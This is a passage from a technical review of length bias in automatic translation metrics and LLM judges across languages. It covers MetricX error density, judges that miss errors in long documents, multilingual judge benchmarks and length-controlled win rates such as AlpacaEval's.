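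MetricX-25, the successor that Juraska and colleagues describe, uses a newer language model, Gemma 3, and accepts much longer texts. Earlier versions limited the total deduction to 25 points. The new version has no limit because annotators now score longer passages without one, and the team expects this to improve the metric's agreement with people on long segments. But the training target is still a sum of deductions, so without a limit the predicted total can keep rising with length. Removing the limit also does not add the missing long, error-free examples.

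### Training on errors per unit of length

To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained MetricX to predict error density, the total deduction divided by the length of the text. A translation with 5 points of deductions in 100 tokens and one with 25 points in 500 tokens both have a density of 0.05. An error-free translation has a density of zero at any length. When scoring new texts, the researchers converted the predicted density back into a total.

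This largely removed the link between length and predicted errors, which supports the view that the training targets had caused it. But the conversion depends on accurate densities. If the model predicted a density of 0.005 for flawless text, the total would still be 0.5 points at 100 tokens and 2.5 at 500.

The change had little effect on agreement with human ratings. The table shows two measures, one for ranking whole translation systems and one for comparing individual translations. Higher is better on both.

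| Text length | Systems, original | Systems, density | Translations, original | Translations, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 86.89 | 87.76 | 58.81 | 58.87 |
| Up to 500 tokens | 87.22 | 87.66 | 66.38 | 65.45 |
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 86.62 | 86.57 | 71.55 | 70.67 |
| Up to 2,000 tokens | 85.86 | 84.70 | 74.53 | 73.09 |

The density model did slightly better on single sentences but lost 1 to 1.5 points on the longest texts. This loss makes sense if length helps predict the human score, since annotators' deductions also add up over a longer text.

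Error density would mislead developers if they compared it across languages. If length is measured in tokens, one minor error in a 200-token Hindi translation gives half the density of the same error in a 100-token French translation. The Hindi text would look better only because the tokenizer splits it into more pieces. Developers could avoid this by converting the density back into a total or by dividing the error count by the length of the shared English source.

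Reference translations also reduce the bias. In the joined-passage test, the versions of MetricX that compare a translation with a reference showed less bias as passages grew, though they still showed some. The researchers suggest that a reference indicates how long a good translation should be. But developers use QE metrics when they have no reference, so this remedy is often unavailable.

### Judges that miss errors in long texts

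*Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025) found that judges report fewer errors in long texts. This seems to contradict the falling scores, because fewer reported errors should raise them.

One study used real machine translations from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese, in which human annotators had marked the errors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the errors in single segments, whole documents and groups of five documents, which averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens respectively, counting both source and translation. All three models found fewer errors when given a whole document than they found in total when given its segments one at a time. For GPT-4o and Haiku, the rankings of translation systems also became less accurate as the input grew.

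Zhang and colleagues compare a long passage with its first segment, while Domhan and Zhu compare it with the sum of all its segments. Both results hold if the number of reported errors grows with length, but more slowly than the text does.

In Domhan and Zhu's English–German results, Sonnet produced a much shorter error list when it read a whole document than when it read the segments separately. The separate lists for a document totalled about 1,000 tokens on average, or roughly 170 for each of its six or so segments. The whole-document list had about 300 tokens. This was longer than the list for one segment, as in the joined-passage test, but less than a third as long as the separate lists combined. List length is only a rough guide to the number of errors, because the lists include explanations and formatting.

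The translations also differ in whether they contain errors. Zhang and colleagues' passages have none, so any error a judge reports is a false alarm. Domhan and Zhu's texts contain real errors, which a judge can miss. The same judge could therefore score a long flawless translation too low and a long poor one too high.

Domhan and Zhu suggest that judges stop early because they have learned to write short answers. In a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99% of responses had fewer than 516 tokens, about half of what a full error list for a document would need. Showing the judges five examples of about the right length only slightly increased the number of errors they listed. Asking for an overall score as well did not solve the problem.

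Two other methods worked better. In focus sentence prompting, the judge receives the whole document but lists the errors in one sentence at a time. This kept the number of reported errors much steadier, especially for GPT-4o, and the errors matched the human annotations more closely in long texts. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples of all three lengths also made its error counts steadier. Only English–German appeared in both the training and test data, but the improvement extended to the other two test directions.

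Since judges miss more errors in longer texts, they could score the same document more leniently in a language that needs more tokens to express it. Domhan and Zhu's data cannot be used to test this, because documents averaged between 474 and 530 tokens in all three translation directions.

### Scoring sentence by sentence

Scoring each sentence and averaging the results keeps deductions from accumulating and avoids the long error lists, but it requires matching the translation's sentences with the source's. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SEGALE, which splits both texts into sentences, aligns them by meaning, and scores each matched pair with an existing metric. Languages divide text into sentences differently, so one long sentence may match several short ones. A sentence without a match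 receives the worst possible score.

The last rule matters because metrics can fail to detect missing text. Wang and colleagues deleted one or two sentences from translations and found that MetricX-24 was not very sensitive to the loss when it scored the joined text. They then deleted 10% of the sentences and compared document scores with human ratings. When SEGALE aligned the sentences, MetricX QE scores had a rank correlation of 0.285 with the ratings, about the same as with the correct alignment (0.283). With an older alignment tool, the correlation was only 0.144.

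Focus sentence prompting does not have this safeguard. It evaluates only the sentences in the translation, so it cannot penalise the omission of a whole sentence, as Domhan and Zhu acknowledge. A system that left out difficult sentences would produce a shorter translation and could receive a better average score.

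## Judge benchmarks that test several languages

Benchmarks that test judges in several languages mostly report accuracy on pairs of responses, which can't show whether length affected the judge's choice. Few benchmarks measure length bias directly, and even fewer report it separately for each language.

### What accuracy by language leaves out

*MM-Eval* covers 18 languages. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the benchmark measures how often 12 judges and reward models prefer the better response. Its creators made the pairs differently in each category, which probably affects which response is longer:

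- In Safety, the better response refuses a harmful request and the worse one complies. Refusals are usually short.
- In Language Hallucination, GPT-4o made the worse response by replacing random words with words from other languages, so the two should have similar lengths.
- In Reasoning, a correct solution to a mathematics problem competes with an incorrect one, and either can be longer.

A preference for long answers should therefore lower accuracy on Safety much more than on Language Hallucination. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the better response in only 8% of Safety pairs, compared with 54% of Language Hallucination pairs. But a judge that rewards compliance with the request regardless of length would also do badly on Safety.

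Average accuracy on Safety was 18.4% lower in low-resource languages (those with little web text) than in English. This could be because length bias is stronger in those languages, because the harmful replies are longer relative to the refusals, or because the graders are worse at recognising harm.

The made-up example below shows why accuracy can't be used to measure a judge's length bias in each language. The judge has no length bias in language A and the same strong bias in languages B and C.

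| Language | Pairs in which the better answer is longer | Accuracy on those pairs | Accuracy on the other pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| C | 70% | 90% | 60% | 81% |

Overall accuracy is the same in A and B, although only B has the bias. It is highest in C, where the better answer is usually longer and the bias therefore raises accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter would reveal the bias, but the main results of *MM-Eval* include neither this split nor the average length gap.

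Most categories also use different items in each language. Graders did better on Reasoning in low-resource languages, probably because the model that wrote the solutions made more obvious mistakes there.

### Vision-language judges in 25 languages

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. Gemini 3 Pro translated the questions and answers from English into 24 other languages.

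They define length bias as a preference for an answer that is longer than the other but incorrect. This leaves open what their percentages are a percentage of. In an earlier English study, *Can Large Vision-Language Models Fairly Evaluate Chart Comprehension and Reasoning?*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) checked whether a judge's wrong choices correlated with answer length. The most likely measure is therefore

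length bias = wrong choices in which the chosen answer was longer / all wrong choices

The results fit this reading. On general questions, Qwen3-VL-32B is wrong in 31% of pairs and Gemma-3-4B in 65%, yet both have a length bias of about 39%. The length bias can't be a share of all pairs, because Qwen's exceeds its total error rate.

The benchmark has two datasets. The general one extends VL-RewardBench, whose pairs already have a known better answer. The other, OpenCQA, has questions about charts, answered by Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5 chose the better answer in each chart pair, so a "wrong" choice there means a disagreement with GPT-5. At least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5 in 93.5% of 300 sampled cases.

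The table gives averages over the 25 languages for the 15 open models.

| Judge | Accuracy, general | Length bias, general | Accuracy, charts | Length bias, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8% | 39.3% | 67.4% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 39.4% | 63.7% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 36.4% | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.9% | 40.2% | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.3% | 34.1% | 56.2% | 51.8% |
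| InternVL-3.5-14B | 58.8% | 37.4% | 66.3% | 66.2% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 52.9% | 39.4% | 63.1% | 67.3% |
| InternVL-3.5-4B | 54.8% | 36.7% | 62.7% | 61.6% |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 53.6% | 37.3% | 57.7% | 51.8% |
| InternVL-3.5-1B | 50.0% | 37.2% | 55.3% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.0% | 37.1% | 57.0% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.0% | 37.6% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.9% | 39.7% | 57.0% | 63.7% |
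| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 49.5% | 35.1% | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.7% | 43.0% | 56.8% | 65.1% |

Among the closed models, which the researchers compared only on general questions, GPT-5 had the lowest length bias and GPT-5 Mini the highest.

Laskar and colleagues treat a lower share of longer answers among a judge's wrong choices as better, but an unbiased judge's share would not be zero. If a judge guessed at random, its share would match the proportion of pairs in which the wrong answer is longer. The researchers don't report that proportion, but InternVL-3.5-1B's accuracy is close to chance, so its results suggest roughly 37% for general questions and 50% for charts.

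By that standard, the general questions show little length bias, since all 15 models are within six points of 37%. On charts, most of the larger models tend to pick longer answers. Assuming the wrong answer is longer in half of the chart pairs, Gemma-3-27B picked the wrong answer in about 61% of the pairs where it was longer and 25% of the pairs where it was shorter.

Some of this preference for longer answers may have causes other than length bias. If GPT-5 favours concise answers, a neutral judge would disagree with it mostly by choosing longer ones. If either Gemini or Claude usually wrote more, judges who preferred that model's style would also appear to prefer length. The instructions also asked judges to consider the level of detail, though they warned against unnecessary verbosity.

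The researchers did not break length bias down by language. They compared position bias, the difference in a judge's accuracy when the two answers swap places, between English and other languages. It was 11.0 points in English and 14.4 in other languages for the Qwen3-VL models, 15.8 and 31.2 for InternVL-3.5, and 5.1 and 10.0 for Gemma-3.

An increase in position bias outside English doesn't show that length bias also increases there. A judge that understands the answers less well might rely more on both order and length, or it might rely on order instead of length. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer has an extreme position bias and no length bias.

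### Damaged answers in four languages

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, measured length bias separately for each language. The method starts from a good reference answer and damages it, so the original should be the better of the two and no person has to label the pair. Several kinds of damage also change the answer's length:

| Damage | Method | Length of the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Remove sentences from the end | Shorter |
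| Missing names | Remove capitalised or name-like words | Shorter |
| Shuffling | Change the order of sentences | Same |
| Wrong numbers | Alter the figures | About the same |
| Padding | Repeat sentences at the end | Longer |

A judge that always picked the longer answer would be right on the first two kinds, wrong on padding and right half the time on the other two. Its overall accuracy would be 60%, so a preference for length raises accuracy on this benchmark. The damage may also differ between languages. For example, the program may remove fewer names in Hindi and Arabic because they have no capital letters.

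Padding tests length bias directly. KC defines verbosity susceptibility as the share of padded pairs in which the judge prefers the padded answer. According to the published formula, the program pads an answer with only one repeated sentence at each of the two severity levels.

KC tested one judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on ten reference answers per language. Five kinds of damage, two severity levels and both answer orders gave 200 judgments per language, 40 of them on padding. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming the judge declared no ties.

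| Language | Accuracy, all damage | Padded answer preferred | Errors on the other four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 7.5% (3 of 40) | 21% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 14% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 17.5% (7 of 40) | 24% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 17.5% (7 of 40) | 38% |

In every language, the judge usually preferred the original answer to the padded one. Hindi was the only language in which padding misled the judge more often than the other kinds of damage did. In Swahili, padding misled the judge less often than the other kinds did, so a preference for padding doesn't explain the judge's low accuracy in that language.

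KC concludes that susceptibility to verbosity depends on the language, but the sample is too small to establish this. Each reference answer supplies four padded judgments, so two answers could account for all seven extra errors in Hindi. KC also took the references separately for each language, so the ten Hindi answers may differ in content from the ten English ones.

*BabelJudge* combines its measures into a reliability score, which ranges from 0.550 for Swahili to 0.714 for Hindi. The score includes a verbosity penalty only when the judge prefers padded answers more than half the time, which did not happen in any of the four languages. Swahili scores low because the judge had low accuracy and gave the same verdict in both answer orders for only 48% of pairs.

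### English, Chinese and mixed-language answers

Translating a pair of answers can change the gap between their lengths even if both keep their meaning. Two answers of 100 and 120 tokens in English might have 110 and 115 in Chinese. If a judge then changes its choice, the cause could be either the language or the smaller gap.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) compares judges' choices before and after translation. Its test, Judge-LS, uses the 419 answer pairs in LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair objectively follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini translated each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. In the table, ties count as half correct.

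| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, mixed | Choices changed, English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% |

Yin did not hold length constant. The instructions told judges to ignore length unless it was directly relevant, but judges may not follow them. An automatic check flagged translations that were much shorter than the original, but it did not detect smaller changes in the length gap.

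Swapping the order of the two English answers changed 9% to 15% of choices, about as many as translation into Chinese did. Many of the choices that changed under translation may therefore be close calls that any small alteration could reverse. The fall in accuracy is clearer evidence that language matters, because random changes in close calls would not consistently favour English.

In a second test, Yin paired the correct English answer with its own Chinese translation, so that the right verdict was a tie.

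| Judge | Tie | English preferred | Chinese preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.6% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 2.6% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

When the judges did choose, they chose Chinese more often. Since Chinese needs far fewer characters than English, this is weak evidence against a preference for more characters. It is even weaker evidence about a preference for more tokens, because the token counts are much closer.

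### Exam answers in two languages

In *Fairness or Fluency*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues compared answers that differed in content as well as language. They took their pairs of correct and incorrect answers from 11,478 professionally translated multiple-choice questions, and told the judges to disregard the language of the answers. Their measure is

preference for English = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

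For example, a judge might be right 85% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% when it is in Swahili. Its preference for English would be 15 percentage points.

Most judges favoured English answers to English questions, but they differed when the question was in another language. Aya Expanse 32B still favoured English answers for nearly every language, while M-Prometheus 14B nearly always favoured answers in the language of the question. A preference for answers that match the question's language could explain M-Prometheus's results but not those of Aya Expanse.

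The researchers neither matched the lengths of the answers nor reported them. Their measure removes one length difference but keeps another, as a simple model shows:

log-odds of choosing English = correctness + λ + β × (English tokens − other tokens)

Here λ is the preference for English itself and β is the effect of each extra token. Each pair has two versions, one with the correct answer in English and one with it in the other language. Averaging over both versions cancels the effect of correctness. If translation lengthens the correct and wrong options by the same factor, averaging also cancels any difference in length between them. The average still includes the effect of the other language's extra tokens.

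Suppose both options have 20 tokens in English and 40 in the other language. If β is −0.01, the judge slightly favours shorter text, which adds 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing English. If β is +0.01, the judge slightly favours longer text, which subtracts 0.2 from those log-odds and could hide part of a real preference for English.

The judges slightly preferred text with lower perplexity, a measure that rises with the average surprise per token, but this explained only part of their preference for English. The researchers fitted one regression with perplexity alone and another that added the language. For M-Prometheus, adding the language improved the fit most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese.

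This comparison doesn't control for length either. Perplexity averages over tokens, so an answer with twice as many tokens can have the same perplexity. Any effect of the extra tokens would then appear in the regression as an effect of the language. For a better test, researchers could write a concise and a detailed version of each answer in both languages, compare all the combinations, and measure how much the preference for English changes when only the length changes.

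### Why English can win in pairs but score lower alone

The graders' preference for English when comparing pairs of answers seems to conflict with *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, in which graders that scored one answer at a time gave higher scores in languages with less web text. One reason both findings can be true is that that study used only poor answers, while each exam pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer.

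On a subset of *MM-Eval* with parallel items in 122 languages, scores for good and bad responses were closer together in languages with less web text. The good response is a coherent reading test, and the bad one mixes a passage, question and answer choices from different tests. *MM-Eval* divides the gap between good and bad scores in each language by the largest gap in any language and averages the results, so a value of 1 means the gap is the same in every language. GPT-4 scored 0.85, Prometheus 2 scored 0.59 and Skywork Llama scored 0.56.

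A fixed bonus per token is unlikely to cause this pattern. The bad responses consist of parts of the same tests as the good ones, so their average lengths should be similar, and a bonus would raise both scores together. A closer look at Prometheus 2 showed that it often praised strengths or criticised flaws that a response did not have.

The following invented scores are consistent with both studies:

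| Answer | Score in English | Score in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 3.5 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 2 |

When scored alone, the incorrect Swahili answer gets one point more than its English version. In a pair, a correct English answer beats an incorrect Swahili one by 3 points, but a correct Swahili answer beats an incorrect English one by only 2.5. If the judge makes more mistakes when the lead is smaller, it will be less accurate when the correct answer is in Swahili and so appear to prefer English. The lead is smaller for correct Swahili answers whenever correct answers lose more points in Swahili than incorrect ones gain.

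Some judges may also have favoured the English answer in a pair because the question was in English. The choice of graders is less likely to be the whole explanation, since both studies used Aya Expanse 32B and M-Prometheus 14B.

Length bias alone can't easily explain both results. Most other languages need more tokens than English for the same content, so a judge that favours more tokens should favour those languages, and one that favours fewer should favour English, whether it compares two answers or scores one. Length could explain both results only if judges respond to it differently in those two settings.

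## Length-controlled win rates and their validation across languages

A benchmark can try to correct its scores for a judge's length bias. The best-known correction is the length-controlled win rate, introduced for AlpacaEval, a set of 805 English instructions for testing chatbots. Researchers now use it in other languages, although the original validation covers only English.

In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a baseline model (GPT-4 Turbo) both answer every instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

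According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the developers did not control for length at first because people also favoured longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, they found that models could gain far more from length than human preferences would justify. The correction therefore estimates what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

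### The regression

The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

log-odds of winning = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The subscript m stands for the tested model, b for the baseline and x for the instruction. The formula has three terms:

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- **Length:** d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ gives the strength of the link between length and winning. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra sentence matters less when an answer is already much longer.
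- **Instruction:** γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b adjusts its effect for the tested model. The baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks, for example.

The second step sets d to zero. The length term disappears, and the controlled win rate is the average of the remaining predictions:

controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic((θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

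Here logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns log-odds into a probability. The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if A scores 60% against B, then B scores 40% against A.

The researchers estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fit the other terms separately for each tested model, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones. φ therefore comes from variation among a single model's answers, and is positive if the model wins more often on instructions where it writes more than the baseline.

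### An example with equal quality

Suppose two models are equally good on every instruction, so the model and instruction terms are zero. The judge favours longer answers with φ = 1, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76, and the predicted win rate is logistic(0.76) = 68%. Setting the length term to zero gives logistic(0) = 50%, the correct win rate for two equally good models.

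The table shows the same calculation for other differences in length.

| Difference in standard deviations | Length term | Raw probability of winning | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 61% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 68% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 72% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 73% | 50% |

The paper does not name the unit of length. Its leaderboard lists average lengths of 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo and 478 for Falcon 7B. These are probably characters, because 2,049 characters make about 350 words, a normal length for a chatbot's answer, while 2,049 words would fill several pages. The unit matters little in English, where character, word and token counts rise roughly in proportion, but it matters more in answers that mix languages or scripts.

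### The English evidence from 2024

Dubois and colleagues first tested whether a model could still raise its score by writing more. They ran six models with three prompts, which asked for as concise an answer as possible, gave no instruction about length, or asked for as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates in percent.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, controlled | Standard, raw | Standard, controlled | Detailed, raw | Detailed, controlled |
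|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

When GPT-4 Turbo was asked for concise or detailed answers, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 23% to 64%. Length control narrowed the range to 42% to 52%. Mixtral's controlled win rate hardly changed with the prompt, but Claude 2.1's was still 12 points higher when it was asked for detail than when it was asked to be concise, enough to move it from below Mixtral to above it. The detailed prompt raised Alpaca's win rate by about half both before and after the correction. Some of the remaining gain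 may be fair, since asking for detail can improve an answer and asking for brevity can remove useful content.

The researchers then compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for this improvement was 0.07, slightly above the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence is only suggestive. The voters may also have favoured longer answers, and the researchers acknowledge that voters may respond to surface features.

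Length control changed some models' rankings substantially. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from a win rate of 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. An open Mistral-based model, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

A developer could try to exploit the correction by shortening bad answers. The researchers tested this by cutting most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters. They left intact only the answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression could then attribute nearly every loss to length, and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, compared with a raw win rate of 3.7%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2% and barely affected ordinary models.

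The paper also tested two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate averages the win rate on instructions where the tested model wrote more than the baseline and the win rate on those where it wrote less. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across the three length prompts | Points gained by truncation |
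|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

### When longer answers are better

Length control can lower a model's win rate even when its longer answers are better. Suppose a model matches the baseline in length and quality on half of the instructions and wins 50% of those comparisons. On the other half, it adds a necessary step that the baseline leaves out, which makes its answers two standard deviations longer, and it wins 72%. Its raw win rate is 61%. A length coefficient of 1 explains both results, so the controlled win rate falls to 50%. The regression uses the length of the answers but not their content, so it adjusts for a useful step just as it would for padding.

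Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a route by which the choice of model affects the judge's verdict, and want to measure the effect that does not pass through length. They acknowledge that comparing models as if their answers were equally long is a simplifying assumption, and that users might not want this comparison. The penalty on φ offers some protection, because the regression then tends to attribute differences in performance to the model before length.

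Length control could unfairly penalize models whose longer answers are better. The best evidence against this objection is the comparison with Chatbot Arena. Removing the effect of length slightly increased the ranking's agreement with human votes, but agreement should have fallen if the extra wins of long answers had mostly reflected better quality. This result is for 38 models taken together, however, and a few of them may still have been scored unfairly low.

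The objection could matter more in languages where models write answers with less content. If a tested model leaves out content in Norwegian that the baseline includes, its answers will be both shorter and worse. Length control would then remove part of the penalty for the missing content. It could remove too much in some languages and not in others, even with the same two models and judge.

### Lengths in several languages

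The correction compares two answers in the same language, so any constant that a judge adds to the score of every answer in that language cancels out. The number of tokens a language needs to express the same text also cancels out if s is computed from that language alone, because doubling every length doubles both d and s and leaves d / s unchanged.

The difference in how many tokens languages need for the same content does not cancel if researchers calculate a single s from all languages together. Suppose two models are equally good, and in English the tested model writes on average 100 tokens more than the baseline. Hindi needs twice as many tokens for the same content, so the average difference there is 200 tokens. Suppose also that the judge responds to length equally strongly in both languages, with φ = 1 when lengths are standardised within each language. The table shows the results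 for a pair of answers with the average difference in length.

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in tokens | 100 | 200 |
| Standard deviation within the language | 200 | 400 |
| Difference standardised within the language | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Difference standardised over both languages | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Controlled result, standardised within the language | 50% | 50% |
| Controlled result, standardised over both languages | 54% | 48% |

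The standard deviation over both languages is about 320 tokens. If the shared coefficient is again 1, the correction removes too little in English and too much in Hindi. The tested model then appears better than the baseline in English and worse in Hindi, even though the models are equally good in both languages.

A length-balanced win rate avoids this problem, because doubling all lengths can't change which of two answers is longer. It is vulnerable to truncation, so it is a poor replacement, but it could serve as a check. If the two methods disagree about only one language, the way lengths were standardised may be the cause.

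Researchers must also decide whether to use the same φ for every language. A shared coefficient is estimated from all the data, but it assumes that length affects the judge equally in each language. If the judge favours long answers in Hindi and ignores length in German, a shared coefficient will correct Hindi win rates too little and German win rates too much.

Separate coefficients avoid that assumption but are less precise. By a rough calculation, for a benchmark with about 500 prompts per language and a model whose answers average one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the margin of error would be about ±4.5 points for the raw win rate and about ±7 for the controlled one. A compromise is to estimate a coefficient for each language but pull it towards the average of all languages, more strongly where there is little data. Researchers could then report how much the result depends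 on this choice.

### Code and answers in the wrong language

Standardising within a language works only if every answer's length changes by the same factor in that language. Answers that contain code do not meet this condition, because code looks much the same in a Hindi answer as in an English one. Suppose that in English, answer A has 200 tokens of prose, and answer B has 100 tokens of prose and 130 of code, so B is 30 tokens longer. If Hindi doubles the prose and leaves the code unchanged, A has 400 tokens and B has 330. A is now 70 tokens longer, and rescaling by a positive constant cannot reverse the sign of the difference.

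Answers that mix two languages cause the same problem. One solution is to give prose and code separate length terms in the regression. Another is to translate the prose of every answer into one language before measuring its length, though the translator may add or remove text.

Answers in the wrong language are harder to handle. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* that Llama 3 8B had this problem in some languages, including Japanese and Russian. GPT-4 gave the model's answers an average score of 9.60 out of 10 in English, 2.21 in Russian and 0.76 in Japanese.

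Answers in the wrong language can distort the correction in the same way as truncated ones. An English answer to a Bengali prompt would probably be unusually short in tokens, and an English answer to a Chinese prompt would be unusually long in characters. The regression could then attribute the model's losses to length rather than language, and raise its controlled win rate. Researchers could prevent this by leaving wrong-language answers out of the regression and counting them as losses afterwards.

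### Two judges on m-ArenaHard

Arena-Hard is a set of difficult English prompts selected from Chatbot Arena conversations, and m-ArenaHard is its multilingual version. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports length-controlled win rates on m-ArenaHard 2.1, which has 498 prompts per language on coding, creative writing and mathematics.

The study tested a method for improving models in several languages without collecting preferences in each language. A model writes 64 answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Training teaches the model to prefer the answer with the highest reward over one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. The researchers applied this to EuroLLM-9B and to aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model. Two judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Magistral Small, chose between each tuned model's answers and those of its original version.

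The table shows the tuned models' length-controlled win rates in percent.

| Language | EuroLLM, Qwen judge | EuroLLM, Magistral judge | aya, Qwen judge | aya, Magistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
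| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |

In English, the tuned aya model's win rate against its original version was 55.5% with Qwen as the judge and 47.4% with Magistral. The paper gives standard errors of up to 2.7 points for the EuroLLM results with the Qwen judge. If the errors for aya are similar, 47.4% is compatible with a tie. But aya's win rates are lower with Magistral than with Qwen in all seven languages, by 9 points on average, which chance cannot easily explain.

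The judges also disagree about which languages tuning helped most. For EuroLLM, English has the highest win rate with Magistral as the judge and the third lowest with Qwen. Whether the method appears to work better in English than in other languages therefore depends on the judge.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that Magistral is the weaker judge in languages other than English. On M-RewardBench, the multilingual benchmark by Gureja and colleagues, it picked the better response in 78.9% of pairs, compared with 90.8% for Qwen. More random errors would pull Magistral's win rates towards 50%. By a rough calculation, though, random errors at these rates would lower Qwen's 66.3% for Dutch only to about 61%, not to Magistral's 53.7%, and they could not move a win rate from above 50% to below it.

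Another possible reason is that the reward model used in training was built on a Qwen model. The tuned models may have learned qualities that Qwen models score highly, and the Qwen judge may then have rewarded those qualities. Length control doesn't remove this kind of preference because it corrects only for the features in its regression.

In Dubois and colleagues' English results, win rates also depend on the judge. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 30% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 21% with Claude 3 Opus and 34% with Mistral Large. All three judges still ranked the five models tested in the same order. Those models differed widely in quality, whereas *CROCO* compares two versions of one model, and a judge's preferences can more easily decide a close comparison.

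The *CROCO* results also give little evidence of how well length control works in each language. The paper reports no raw win rates, so the size of the correction is unknown. It does not specify the unit of length or whether the regression was fitted separately for each language. The choice of unit could affect the results because some of the prompts ask for code.

### Raw and controlled win rates in five languages

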